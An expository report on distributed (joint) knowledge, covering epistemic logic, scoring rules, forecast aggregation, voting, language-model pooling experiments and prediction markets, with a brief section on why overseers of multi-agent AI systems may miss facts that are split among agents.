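# Drawing out knowledge that several AI models or experts hold jointly but none holds alone

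## What does it mean for several models or people to know something jointly?

A group of people or machines knows something jointly when the answer follows from its members' combined knowledge but no member can work it out alone. Logicians have studied this since the 1980s under the name distributed knowledge, and economists have studied what the separate pieces are worth to someone making a decision. The subject now also comes up in AI, because people give one task to several models that each see a different part of the facts.

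*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a small example. A customer orders a part that comes with one of two connector types, A or B. One party has seen only the order, another has seen only the delivered part, and the question is whether the two match. Suppose both types are equally likely in the order and in the delivery, and the two are independent. Whichever type the first party sees in the order, the delivered part is equally likely to be A or B, so that party correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. The second party gives the same answer for the same reason. Together, though, they have enough information to know for certain whether the part matches the order. If one party tells the other which type it saw, the other can work out the answer. Exchanging only their estimates would not help, because each party's estimate is 50% whatever it saw.

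### Distributed knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), two computer scientists who wanted to reason about networks of machines, gave the standard definition in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. The two later wrote a textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi. Its first chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, calls this imaginary person the "wise man" and gives an example. Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Together, Alice and Charlie have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan.

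The formal version uses possible worlds. A person knows a fact if it holds in every world that the person cannot rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if it holds in every world that no member can rule out. The connector example has four worlds, AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter describes the order and the second describes the part. Suppose the truth is AA. The party with the order cannot rule out AA or AB, and the party with the part cannot rule out AA or BA. AA is the only world that neither can rule out, and the connectors match in it, so the pair has distributed knowledge of a match.

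Halpern and Moses rank distributed knowledge as the weakest state of group knowledge. Next comes the state in which someone in the group knows the fact, then the state in which everyone knows it, then the state in which everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end for common knowledge. Anything that one member knows also counts as distributed knowledge, so the term includes cases where nobody needs to pool anything. Here, "joint knowledge" will mean only distributed knowledge that no member has alone. Halpern and Moses call the change from distributed knowledge to somebody knowing the fact "fact discovery". Their example is the detection of deadlock in a computer system, where several processes wait for one another and none can proceed. The evidence of the deadlock is spread across the system until a detection algorithm collects it.

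Distributed knowledge can include things the members could not find out by talking, as Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) show in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*. Their counterexample, adapted to the connectors, is the sentence "the connectors match and the party with the order does not know it". Before anyone speaks, the sentence may be true and follow from the pooled facts. But the party with the order can never come to know it, because learning the first half makes the second half false. This problem does not affect plain questions about the world, whose answers stay the same while people talk. The definition also leaves open how the members would share what they know, or whether they have words for it, which matters more in practice. Ågotnes and Wáng suggest reading distributed knowledge as the knowledge of a third party outside the group who somehow has access to what every member knows.

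The definition also assumes perfect reasoning. In the possible-worlds picture, everyone knows all the logical consequences of what they know, which the textbook acknowledges no real robot will manage. Comparing two letters is easy, but in harder cases the pooled facts may imply an answer that nobody has the time or computing power to work out.

### Forecasts and how to score them

Most evidence makes an answer more or less likely without proving it, so joint knowledge also needs a definition in terms of probabilities. The prior is the probability of an answer before anyone sees evidence. Each participant then receives a signal, a private piece of information, and updates the prior to a forecast, the probability of the answer given only that signal. The pooled forecast is the probability an ideal reasoner would give after seeing everyone's signals. In the connector example, the prior and both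 forecasts are 50%, while the pooled forecast is either 0% or 100%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates Bayesian updating with a disease that one person in a thousand has and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for a sick person as for a healthy one. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 1%. With five tests, the calculation is harder. If test B tends to give a false alarm whenever test A does, counting both positive results in full makes the estimate too high. If two tests detect different subtypes of the disease, they complement each other. Combining the results correctly therefore requires knowing how the tests are related.

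The same applies to pooled forecasts in general. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) assigns the pooled forecast to a hypothetical "omniscient expert", a probabilistic version of the logicians' wise man. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) specifies that such an expert must know all the signals and the distribution they come from. Someone who sees only the forecasts may have much less information.

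To say how much a signal helps, one needs a way to grade forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if any other statement does worse. The squared-error or Brier score, one of the losses that *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists, has this property. Let Y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A forecast of q then costs (Y − q)², and lower is better. Someone who believes the probability is p and states q expects to lose

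p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot affect the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q = p, so forecasters expect the lowest loss when they report what they believe. Some natural-looking rules, such as absolute error, |Y − q|, can reward exaggeration instead. Under that rule, someone who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

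The formula also gives an honest forecaster's expected loss, p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at certainty.

### Substitutes and complements

What is a signal worth to someone who already has another one? Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2007), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, define the terms by marginal value. Write V with a subscript for the best expected result a decision-maker can get with the signals named there. Two signals are substitutes if

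V₁ − V∅ ≥ V₁,₂ − V₂,

that is, if the first signal is worth at least as much on its own as on top of the second. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way.

Take a machine that is as likely to be faulty as sound, and two sensors that are each right 70% of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with each other. With no reading the expected squared error is 0.25. One reading moves the forecast to 70% or 30%, and the error falls to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With two readings, the sensors agree 58% of the time, the forecast for whatever they agree on is 0.49/0.58, or about 84.5%, and the expected error is 0.131. The other 42% of the time they cancel out, which leaves the forecast at 50% and the error at 0.25. The average is 0.181. Set beside the two connector facts, the numbers look like this:

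| | No signal | One signal | Both signals | Gain from the first | Further gain from the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 70% sensors | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.181 | 0.04 | 0.029 |
| Two connector facts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The sensors are mild substitutes, because the second adds almost three quarters as much value as the first. The connector facts are the most extreme kind of complement, because either one is worthless alone and adding the other provides all the value.

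These numbers follow from the fact that, under squared error, a signal's value is the average squared distance it moves the forecast. A first sensor always moves it by 0.2, and 0.2² is 0.04. A first connector fact does not move it at all, while the second moves it from 50% to one end of the scale, and 0.5² is 0.25. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove a general version, with other measures of distance for other decisions. They show that signals are substitutes if, on average, they move one's belief less the more one already knows.

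The connector example uses even odds for simplicity, but the two facts are also complementary when the odds are uneven. If type A has a 60% chance in both places, learning the first fact cuts the expected error by about 0.01, and then learning the second cuts it by another 0.24.

Economists disagree about how strict the definition should be. Börgers and colleagues require the inequality to hold in every decision problem that depends on the same unknown. The connector facts still count as complements under this requirement. The first example of complements in their paper has the same structure, with two signals that are each independent of the truth but together reveal it. The sensors no longer count as substitutes. Börgers and colleagues prove that two symmetric signals about a yes-or-no matter are substitutes only if they are perfectly correlated, like two advisers who work from the same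 sources and always tell you the same thing.

For some decisions, the same two sensors are complements. Suppose replacing the machine saves 1 if it is faulty and wastes 4 if it is sound, so that replacement is worthwhile only when the probability of a fault is above 80%. One sensor can raise that probability to at most 70%, so alone it is worth nothing. Two sensors that agree on a fault raise it to 84.5%, which is enough to justify replacement, and having both is worth 0.065 on average.

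Chen and Waggoner regard the demand for universality as a fatal flaw in many applications, and they define "substitutes" and "complements" for one decision problem at a time. In their example, rain is likely when the temperature is close to the dew point, so the two readings are complements for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. For someone choosing a coat, the readings are substitutes, because either one provides most of the useful information. These definitions are more useful for anyone with a particular question to answer, and the rest of this report uses them. Under them, two sources can be called redundant only with respect to a specific question.

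The machine-replacement case follows a general rule. Suppose someone has two sources of information and must choose from a finite list of actions, and nothing the first source could reveal would by itself change the choice. In *All Substitution Is Local*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that learning what the first source reveals can never make the second less valuable, and may make it more valuable. In their worked example, a source with zero value on its own raises the value of another by a quarter, because it rules out a possibility that the other source cannot separate from the rest. So it would be a mistake to drop a participant because their information alone would not change the choice.

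Real participants also rarely hold just one clean signal. Chen and Waggoner describe two people who each have a copy of the same fact plus one half of a connector-style pair. A tiny change in how many points each part of the question is worth can flip whether their two bundles, as a whole, count as substitutes or complements. Two AI models could likewise know nearly all the same things and still each hold a different half of one particular answer.

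### Lone experts, repeated readings and split facts

People say "the group knows" in very different situations. Sometimes one member has the answer. If a third colleague has seen both the order and the part, the task is to find her and distinguish her from people who only sound sure.

Sometimes many members hold noisy versions of the same evidence, as the sensors do. Each forecast leans toward the truth more often than not, and combining them cancels some of the errors. Chu and Shen point out that when the readings are independent given the truth, the forecasts alone are enough to recover the pooled forecast.

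Sometimes each member holds a part that matters only in combination with the others. Börgers and colleagues give the example of an enemy's coded messages and the code, each useless without the other. In such cases no single member is the expert, and nobody has made an error that could be cancelled out. What follows is about these split facts. Some are harder to handle than the connectors, such as the hidden profiles that psychologists construct, where the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option. Traders with complementary signals can also have reason to withhold them.

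### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Science has at least one well-documented case. It concerns Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers clamp shut. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, brought together two sets of medical articles. Among other findings, one set reported that dietary fish oil can make blood less viscous, and the other that some Raynaud's patients have abnormally viscous blood. Together they suggest that fish oil might help such patients, but nobody had published that conclusion. The two sets did not cite each other, and other articles did not cite them together. Swanson and Smalheiser later searched for this pattern systematically (*Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, 1996). Swanson was not a physician, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes, so he came closer than most to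 the outsider in the logicians' definition.

Two years later doctors at Albany Medical College reported a trial of fish oil in 32 patients, which Swanson (1989) presented as support for the method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), is more qualified. Patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and the doctors timed how long their fingers could be exposed to cold before an attack. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from about 31 minutes to 46.5. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, five of eleven on fish oil no longer had an attack at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit. The result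 is decent support for a hypothesis drawn from published papers, but it comes from one small trial. Swanson's next case, a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, rested on eleven indirect connections, and by 1996 more than twelve research groups had reported findings that supported it.

The case is messier than the connectors. Pooling the articles did not yield certainty, and Swanson and Smalheiser say they aim only to point out an association worth testing, not to prove it. They also admit that nobody can tell whether some doctor had already made the connection privately, since they can check only the printed record. The Albany doctors had their own rationale, which was that these fatty acids help blood vessels cope with a poor blood supply.

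The biggest difference from the connectors example, where everyone knows what to compare, is that nobody had asked the question. The Medline database of medical articles held eight million records when Swanson and Smalheiser wrote, and the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of articles. Someone has to suspect that two pieces of knowledge belong together before pooling them can help.

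### Why overseers of AI may meet such questions

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, either because the systems are more capable than their supervisors or because they produce too much. An oversight protocol is a set procedure that a person or a weaker model uses to get reliable answers from such systems. In one such protocol, two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

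A single model will know the answer to many of an overseer's questions. But people increasingly divide work among agents, which also divides the facts among them. For example, one agent may have read a program's source code while another has read the logs of the machines it runs on. Working out whether last week's change caused an outage may require one line from the code and one time stamp from the logs. Sometimes the division is deliberate, as when a company keeps the agent that handles customer records away from the payment system. The overseer then faces a problem of fact discovery and would like to be the outsider who sees everything, but has to rely on what the agents report.

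If the overseer asks each agent only how likely the answer is, the replies may not reveal that the relevant facts are split among the agents. An agent that holds half the answer can give the same 50% as an agent that has never heard of the order.

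## Why do votes and averaged forecasts lose such knowledge?

An overseer who gets several answers to the same question will usually count or average them. Both methods are mathematically justified if each participant's evidence bears on the answer even on its own, but in the connector example it doesn't.

### Counting votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that still underlies many arguments for majority voting. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the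 probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Three people who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. With 101 people who are each right only 60% of the time, the figure is about 98%.

It is hard to ensure that voters' errors are independent, because voters who never speak to each other may still have heard the same lying witness. If we consider only cases with the same witness and the same evidence, the remaining errors may well be independent. But when the witness lies, most voters are probably wrong, so the other assumption, that voters are right more than half the time, fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two assumptions almost never hold together.

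In the connectors example, the competence condition fails because neither fact alone favors a yes or a no. Adding a hundred more witnesses to the order and a hundred more to the delivery doesn't help, because each of them still has to guess at random, and the majority is as likely to be wrong as right.

A larger group sometimes does worse than a smaller one. In *Collective Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian List considers a tenure committee that should promote a candidate only if she excels at both teaching and research. Suppose each member is right 65% of the time on each point, independently. A member recognizes a deserving candidate only 0.65², or 42%, of the time. Because that is below one half, Condorcet's theorem implies that a larger committee is more likely to turn a deserving candidate down.

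### Voting on the parts

A yes-or-no ballot can record a connector type, so the overseer can fix the problem by changing the question. Suppose three people saw the order and three others saw the part, both were type A, and one person misread the order.

| | Was type A ordered? | Was type A delivered? | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who saw the order | yes, yes, no | (not asked) | a coin toss each |
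| Three people who saw the part | (not asked) | yes, yes, yes | a coin toss each |
| Majority | yes | yes | no information |

The overseer ignores the last column and works out from the other two that the connectors match. The majority also outvotes the person who misread the order, because the voters do meet Condorcet's assumptions on that question.

List calls this the distributed premise-based procedure. Each subgroup votes only on the premise it specializes in, and the group derives the conclusion from those votes. In his example, twenty people judge two premises. If everyone votes on both premises and each person is right 60% of the time, the majority gets each premise right with probability 0.755. If the group splits into two teams of ten, and specializing raises each person's reliability to 70%, the probability rises to 0.850, even though each team has half as many voters. The case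 for splitting is stronger with the connectors, because the people left out of each vote know nothing about that premise.

Voting on premises and voting on the conclusion can also give opposite results when everyone has an opinion on everything. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List takes an example from the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to choose between one legislative chamber and two. In simplified form, the Assembly had three groups of about equal size. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would provide it. The reactionaries agreed that two chambers would bring stability but didn't want it. The radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. So two thirds of the Assembly wanted stability, two thirds thought two chambers would bring it, and two thirds opposed two chambers. The Assembly voted on whether to have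 two chambers, and the proposal lost.

Under the premise-based procedure, members who dislike the conclusion the premises lead to can misreport their view of one of them, as both the reactionaries and the radicals would have had reason to do. Whoever picks the premises also has some control over the result. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) prove that, under certain constraints they consider reasonable, a premise-based procedure is better than any other at getting both the decision and the reasons for it right, but note that it isn't always easy to carry out. Someone has to break the question into parts and know whom to ask about each, which nobody had done for fish oil and Raynaud's disease before Swanson.

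### Averaging and adding forecasts

Forecasts carry more information than votes because they show how sure each participant is. The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take their arithmetic mean. The main alternatives use log-odds, logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. As Neyman explains, log-odds are convenient because they make evidence additive. A forecaster's log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of the new evidence.

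With n participants who forecast P₁ to Pₙ, the three rules are:

- arithmetic mean: P = (P₁ + … + Pₙ)/n
- summed log-odds: logit P = logit P₁ + … + logit Pₙ
- corrected Bayesian pooling: logit P = logit P₁ + … + logit Pₙ − (n − 1) logit P₀

Here P₀ is the prior or, if the participants share some evidence, the forecast based on that evidence alone. Every individual forecast already includes P₀, so the sum includes it n times, and the corrected rule subtracts the n − 1 extra copies. The result is exactly the pooled forecast if the private signals are independent given the answer and the shared evidence.

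Chu and Shen tested the three rules on a monitoring task in which a machine is as likely to be faulty as sound. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. They also see a shared inspection, which is right 75% of the time in half of the cases and worthless in the other half. Suppose a good inspection indicates a fault, two sensors agree with it and the third doesn't. The inspection alone gives a 75% chance of a fault. Given what each one knows, the agents correctly forecast 87.5%, 87.5% and 56.25%. The third sensor's reading cancels out one of the other two, which leaves the inspection and one agreeing sensor, so the right answer from all the evidence is 87.5%. The table shows each rule's result for these forecasts and its average loss over the whole task in Chu and Shen's runs (lower is better).

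| Rule | Chance of a fault in this case | Average loss over the task |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 77.1% | 0.514 |
| Summed log-odds | 98.4% | 0.560 |
| Corrected pooling | 87.5% | 0.440 |

Taking the mean treats three partly separate pieces of evidence as three opinions about the same evidence, so the result is too close to the middle. Summing the log-odds counts the inspection three times, which produces an overconfident forecast.

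Corrected pooling can also go wrong if its independence assumption fails. In an example from Neyman, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and two experts forecast whether tomorrow's toss will come up heads. Each has seen one past toss, which was heads, so each says 2/3. The right pooled forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different ones, but the two forecasts alone don't show which is the case. Corrected pooling gives 4/5 either way, because it assumes the tosses are independent given tomorrow's result. Even separate tosses are not, since both also reveal something about the coin's bias.

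Forecasters often deal with this by averaging and then pushing the result away from the prior. Neyman calls this method extremizing, and it has improved forecasts in practice. It doesn't help with the connectors, because the average there equals the prior.

### Reporting loss

How much is lost when participants report exact forecasts instead of their signals? Chu and Shen measure this with the logarithmic loss, which charges a forecaster −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The unit is the nat. A forecast of 50% always costs ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. They define reporting loss as

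I(Y; U | S, P*) = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U).

Y is the answer, U is all the private evidence combined, S is the evidence that everyone shares, and P* is the list of forecasts that participants would give if they reasoned perfectly. H is conditional entropy, the lowest average loss achievable with the information after the bar. I is conditional mutual information, the average gain from seeing the private evidence for someone who already has the shared evidence and the forecasts. The definition doesn't count participants' mistakes, because P* contains only perfectly reasoned forecasts.

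For two 70% sensors with no shared evidence, the reporting loss is zero. A forecast of 70% means that the sensor indicated a fault and 30% means that it didn't, so the forecasts reveal the readings. The best achievable loss is about 0.541 nats whether we use the forecasts or the readings. For the connectors, the best achievable loss is ln 2 with the two 50% forecasts and zero with the types, so the reporting loss is ln 2, all of the initial uncertainty.

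This total loss depends on the even odds. If type A instead has a 60% chance in both the order and the delivery, someone who sees A forecasts a 60% chance of a match, and someone who sees B forecasts 40%. The reporting loss is then zero, because a reader who knows exactly how the forecasts arose can work out the types from them. But the usual rules still fail. If both parties saw B, both forecast 40%, and corrected pooling gives a 29% chance of a match when a match is certain. If the odds were 50.1% to 49.9%, rounding the forecasts to whole percentages would destroy the information, because both forecasts would become 50%.

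### Tests on language models

Chu and Shen ran their experiments mainly on two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. They generated each case from odds that they gave the models, so the right forecast could be calculated exactly. In the monitoring task, corrected pooling matched the right forecast to within rounding for all 32 combinations of readings with both models. It did as well as giving a model the readings themselves.

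The compatibility task was a larger version of the connector example. One agent saw an order's requirements and another saw a product's specifications. The product was compatible if it had the right connector type and met the capacity and temperature requirements. Corrected pooling got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying facts got all 60. The agents' forecasts were exact, so the errors came from sharing forecasts instead of facts.

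Even the score of 44 out of 60 (73%) makes the forecasts look more informative than they were. Always answering "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible. The forecasts contain some information about capacity and temperature but none about the connector type, and no rule that uses only the forecasts can beat always answering "incompatible" on the full set of 64. When the question was only about the connector, all three pooling rules got two of four cases right, which is what guessing would be expected to achieve. They also did no better than a 50% forecast in a lookup task, where one agent had a manual and another knew which entry mattered.

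The third experiment tested a range of reporting losses. Two agents each had a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the two bits were equal gave a further clue about the answer, but neither bit alone did. Chu and Shen varied the reliability of the sensors and the clue to create nine settings with theoretical losses from zero to 0.693 nats. They measured how much worse corrected pooling did than a model that read all the facts. For the 27-billion-parameter model, this difference was within 0.020 nats of the theoretical loss in every setting.

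Three of the settings were equally hard, in that a perfect reasoner with all the facts would have lost 0.300 nats in each. Their theoretical reporting losses were 0.074, 0.306 and 0.393, and the measured penalties were 0.069, 0.325 and 0.393. So the penalty rose with the amount of information the forecasts left out, and the difficulty of the question can't explain it. The reporting loss follows mathematically from the task, so no model could have avoided it. The close match shows that this model calculated its forecasts, and used the full facts, almost perfectly.

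Passing on the facts helps only if the recipient can use them. The smaller model gave 19 invalid answers in 288 attempts when it had all the facts. Chu and Shen penalized each of these heavily, and with the penalties included, pooling forecasts beat passing on the facts in six of the nine settings.

### When the aggregator doesn't know how the evidence fits together

Corrected pooling needs a known prior and conditionally independent evidence, but an overseer often has only the forecasts. *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, which introduced the "omniscient expert" as a benchmark, studies what an aggregator can guarantee in that situation. It measures regret, the aggregator's expected squared error minus the omniscient expert's, in the worst case that the assumptions allow. It assumes that all the experts report honestly and reason perfectly.

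| What the aggregator can assume | Lowest regret it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the evidence fits together | 0.25 |
| Two experts, one of whom knows everything the other does, though the aggregator can't tell which | 0.0225 |
| Two experts whose evidence is independent given the answer, unknown prior | between 0.0225 and 0.0226 |
| Very many such experts with equally good evidence, unknown prior | close to 0.25 |
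| Any number of experts whose evidence is independent given the answer, known prior | 0 |

Always answering 50% gives a regret of at most 0.25, so the first row means that no rule can guarantee a better result than ignoring the experts. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* proves this with an example that has the same structure as the connectors. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) shows that the best regret any rule can guarantee is still 0.25 even if the aggregator knows how often each expert gives each forecast. With the connectors, that record would contain only forecasts of 50%.

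If one expert knows everything the other does, the aggregator can do much better than averaging. Suppose one expert knows nothing and says 50%, while the other knows the answer. The average is 25% or 75%, giving a regret of 0.0625. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* reduces this to 0.0225, the lowest possible, by giving more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. For two experts with conditionally independent evidence, its method uses the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior and then applies the corrected rule, for a regret of 0.0260. Chen and colleagues reduced this to just under 0.0226 with a simple formula based on log-odds.

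Having more experts can widen the gap between the aggregator and the omniscient expert, because the omniscient expert benefits from the extra evidence and the aggregator may not. Suppose three quarters of a large crowd say 75% and the rest say 25%. If the prior was 50%, the evidence may be of a kind that produces this pattern only when the answer is yes. But if the prior was 70%, the same pattern can mean that the answer is no, because with a yes about 96% of the crowd would have said 75%. An aggregator who doesn't know the prior can't tell the two cases apart, however large the crowd. One who does know it can use corrected pooling.

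The first row of the table may set too hard a test, since it allows any evidence at all. An easier case is when the experts' signals are substitutes, meaning that each new signal adds less the more signals one already has. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, measure a rule's success as the share it achieves of the possible improvement over the prior, in squared error. With k experts whose signals are substitutes, copying the forecast of an expert picked at random achieves at least 1/k of that improvement. This is because the signals' separate values must add up to at least their joint value, so the average signal is worth at least 1/k of the total.

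But under this assumption no rule can guarantee more than 1/k. The proof for two experts roughly runs as follows. Suppose a coin is tossed and the result announced. On heads, both experts learn the answer, and on tails, each gets half of a connector-style pair. Averaged over the coin, the first signal is worth exactly as much as the second, so the signals just qualify as substitutes. But on tails both experts report the prior, which gives a rule no information to use, so no rule can achieve more than half of the possible improvement. For more experts, Neyman and Roughgarden use secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret so that a chosen number of people can reconstruct it together but any smaller number learn nothing.

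They therefore propose a stricter condition, projective substitutes. For any two groups of experts, revealing any one expert's signal to both groups must never make the first group worse at predicting the second's forecast. Under this condition, averaging two forecasts achieves at least 70.6% of the possible improvement, compared with 50% for a random expert. With seven experts, averaging guarantees 24.8% and a random expert 14.3%. For a large number of experts k, averaging guarantees about 1.87/k, and no rule can guarantee more than 2/k without using the prior. An aggregator who knows the prior can extremize the average suitably and guarantee 76.0% with two experts and 31.4% with seven.

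The connectors fail this condition. At first the party with the order can predict the other party's forecast perfectly, because it is always 50%. Once the party with the part also learns what was ordered, it forecasts 0% or 100%, and the party with the order can't predict which. To rely on the guarantee for averaging, an overseer therefore needs some reason other than the forecasts to believe that the facts aren't split in this way.

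## When does a prediction market reveal what its traders jointly know?

Traders in a prediction market can react to each other, unlike people who vote or submit forecasts for an average, who each report once. They buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and everyone sees the price, so each trader can learn from earlier trades. If a contract pays $1 when the connectors match, people usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance of a match. Whether the price ends up at the pooled forecast depends on what the contract pays for and on whether traders gain by revealing what they know.

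### Markets run by a scoring rule

Theorists mostly study a design called the market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003. An operator posts an opening probability, and traders take turns changing it. Once everyone knows the outcome, each trade earns

ln p(new) − ln p(old),

where p(old) and p(new) are the probabilities, before and after the trade, of the outcome that actually occurred. Someone who raises the price from 50% to 80% earns 0.47 if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it doesn't. In other words, traders earn the amount by which they reduce the logarithmic loss. On their last trade they can't affect p(old) and have no later trades to protect, so they do best by moving the price to their honest forecast.

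The payments add up to the log of the final probability minus the log of the opening one, because the terms in between cancel. An operator who opens at 50% therefore never pays more than ln 2, or about 0.693. This subsidy gives people a reason to trade. Ostrovsky (2012) explains in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that the same market can also be run as an automated dealer who buys and sells contracts at a price that moves with each sale. Companies such as Ford, Chevron and General Electric have used such markets internally.

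### Two markets on the same facts

Ann saw the order and Ben saw the delivered part. As before, types A and B are equally likely in each. Suppose first that the contract pays if both connectors are type A. The opening price is 25%, Ann trades first, and both traders are honest.

| Ann saw | Ben saw | Price after Ann | Price after Ben | Ann earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
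| A | B | 50% | 0% | −0.405 | 0.693 |
| B | A or B | 0% | 0% | 0.288 | 0 |

If Ann saw type B, she knows the contract is worthless and moves the price to zero. If she saw type A, she moves it to 50%. Ben can tell from the price which type she saw, so he moves it to the value implied by what they both know. Ann sometimes loses money on an honest trade, but she earns 0.216 on average.

Now suppose the contract pays if the connectors match, and the price opens at 50%. Ann's forecast is 50% whichever type she saw, so she doesn't move the price. Ben learns nothing from this, and his forecast is also 50%. The price stays at 50% however many turns they take, even though the operator would pay 0.693 to anyone who moved it to the right answer.

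Ann could use a code, such as moving the price to 51% for type A and 49% for type B. If Ben understood it, he would move the price to the right answer and earn about 0.693 on average. Ann would lose a tiny amount, so she has no reason to use the code unless she and Ben have agreed to share the profit.

### Which contracts always reach the right price

The difference between these two contracts follows from a general theorem. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005), in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, consider n traders who each hold one private bit, a 0 or a 1. A contract pays $1 if some known function of the bits equals 1. In each round every trader bids an honest forecast, and the average bid becomes the public price. They prove that the price reaches the true value for every possible prior if and only if the function is a weighted threshold function. Such a function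 assigns each bit a weight and equals 1 exactly when the weighted sum reaches a fixed threshold. The same result holds for honest traders under a market scoring rule.

If type A is written as 1 and type B as 0, "both are type A" is a threshold function, with weights of one half and a threshold of 1. "The connectors match" is not a threshold function, because for any weights w₁ and w₂, the two matching cases have sums of 0 and w₁ + w₂, and the two mismatched cases have sums of w₁ and w₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so both matching cases can't reach the threshold while both mismatched cases fall short. Of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, only "match" and "mismatch" are not threshold functions.

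To see why threshold functions work, suppose the price has settled strictly between 0 and 1 and nobody can learn anything more from it. An earlier theorem about common knowledge implies that every trader's forecast then equals the price. No trader's own bit therefore gives any further information about the answer, so among the combinations of bits that are still possible, each bit is 1 just as often when the answer is yes as when it is no. The weighted sum must then have the same average in the yes cases as in the no cases. This is a contradiction, because every yes case reaches the threshold and every no case falls short of it. The price can therefore settle only at 0 or 1, and that value must be correct because the prices never rule out the true combination.

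For any other function, Feigenbaum and colleagues construct a prior that works like the connectors. The answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and each bit alone gives no information about it, so everyone bids 50% forever.

When the price converges, it takes at most as many rounds as there are traders, since each new price gives the traders one more linear equation about their bits. Some contracts can need at least half that many rounds. One example is a contract on whether adding two n-digit binary numbers produces a final carry. If each of the 2n digits belongs to a different trader, some cases need n rounds.

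A contract that fails the condition gets stuck only under some priors. *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market* (Ueda, 2020) shows that a market on whether the number of 1s is even or odd does converge if the bits are independent and all biased to the same degree. The first price reveals how many bits are 1, so every trader can tell whether that number is even or odd. With uneven odds, Ben can therefore read Ann's type from the price, though rounding can destroy that information, as it can with reported forecasts.

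### Traders who plan ahead

Real traders may stay quiet, or even push the price the wrong way, to profit later. Ostrovsky asks when the price still ends up at the pooled forecast, and his answer depends on whether the contract is separable. A contract is non-separable if, under some prior, all traders are certain to agree on its value whatever signals they receive, even though their pooled information would sometimes imply a different value. Otherwise, it is separable. The matching contract is non-separable because, with even odds, both traders always value it at 50 cents, but it is always worth either $0 or $1.

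In Ostrovsky's model, traders take infinitely many turns within a fixed period, each turn shorter than the last. He proves that in every Nash equilibrium (where no trader can gain by changing strategy alone), the price of a separable contract converges to its value given the traders' pooled information. For a non-separable contract, there is some prior and equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to that value. The result holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, and he proves a version for a more conventional market in which some people trade for reasons unrelated to the contract's value.

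The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who sees only the prices and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settle while the contract's value is still uncertain, separability guarantees that some trader's forecast can differ from the price, and that this trader could make a profit that doesn't shrink toward zero, no matter how late the trade. A trader who never takes such a profit isn't playing an equilibrium strategy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and Ostrovsky leaves that question open for the basic scoring-rule market.

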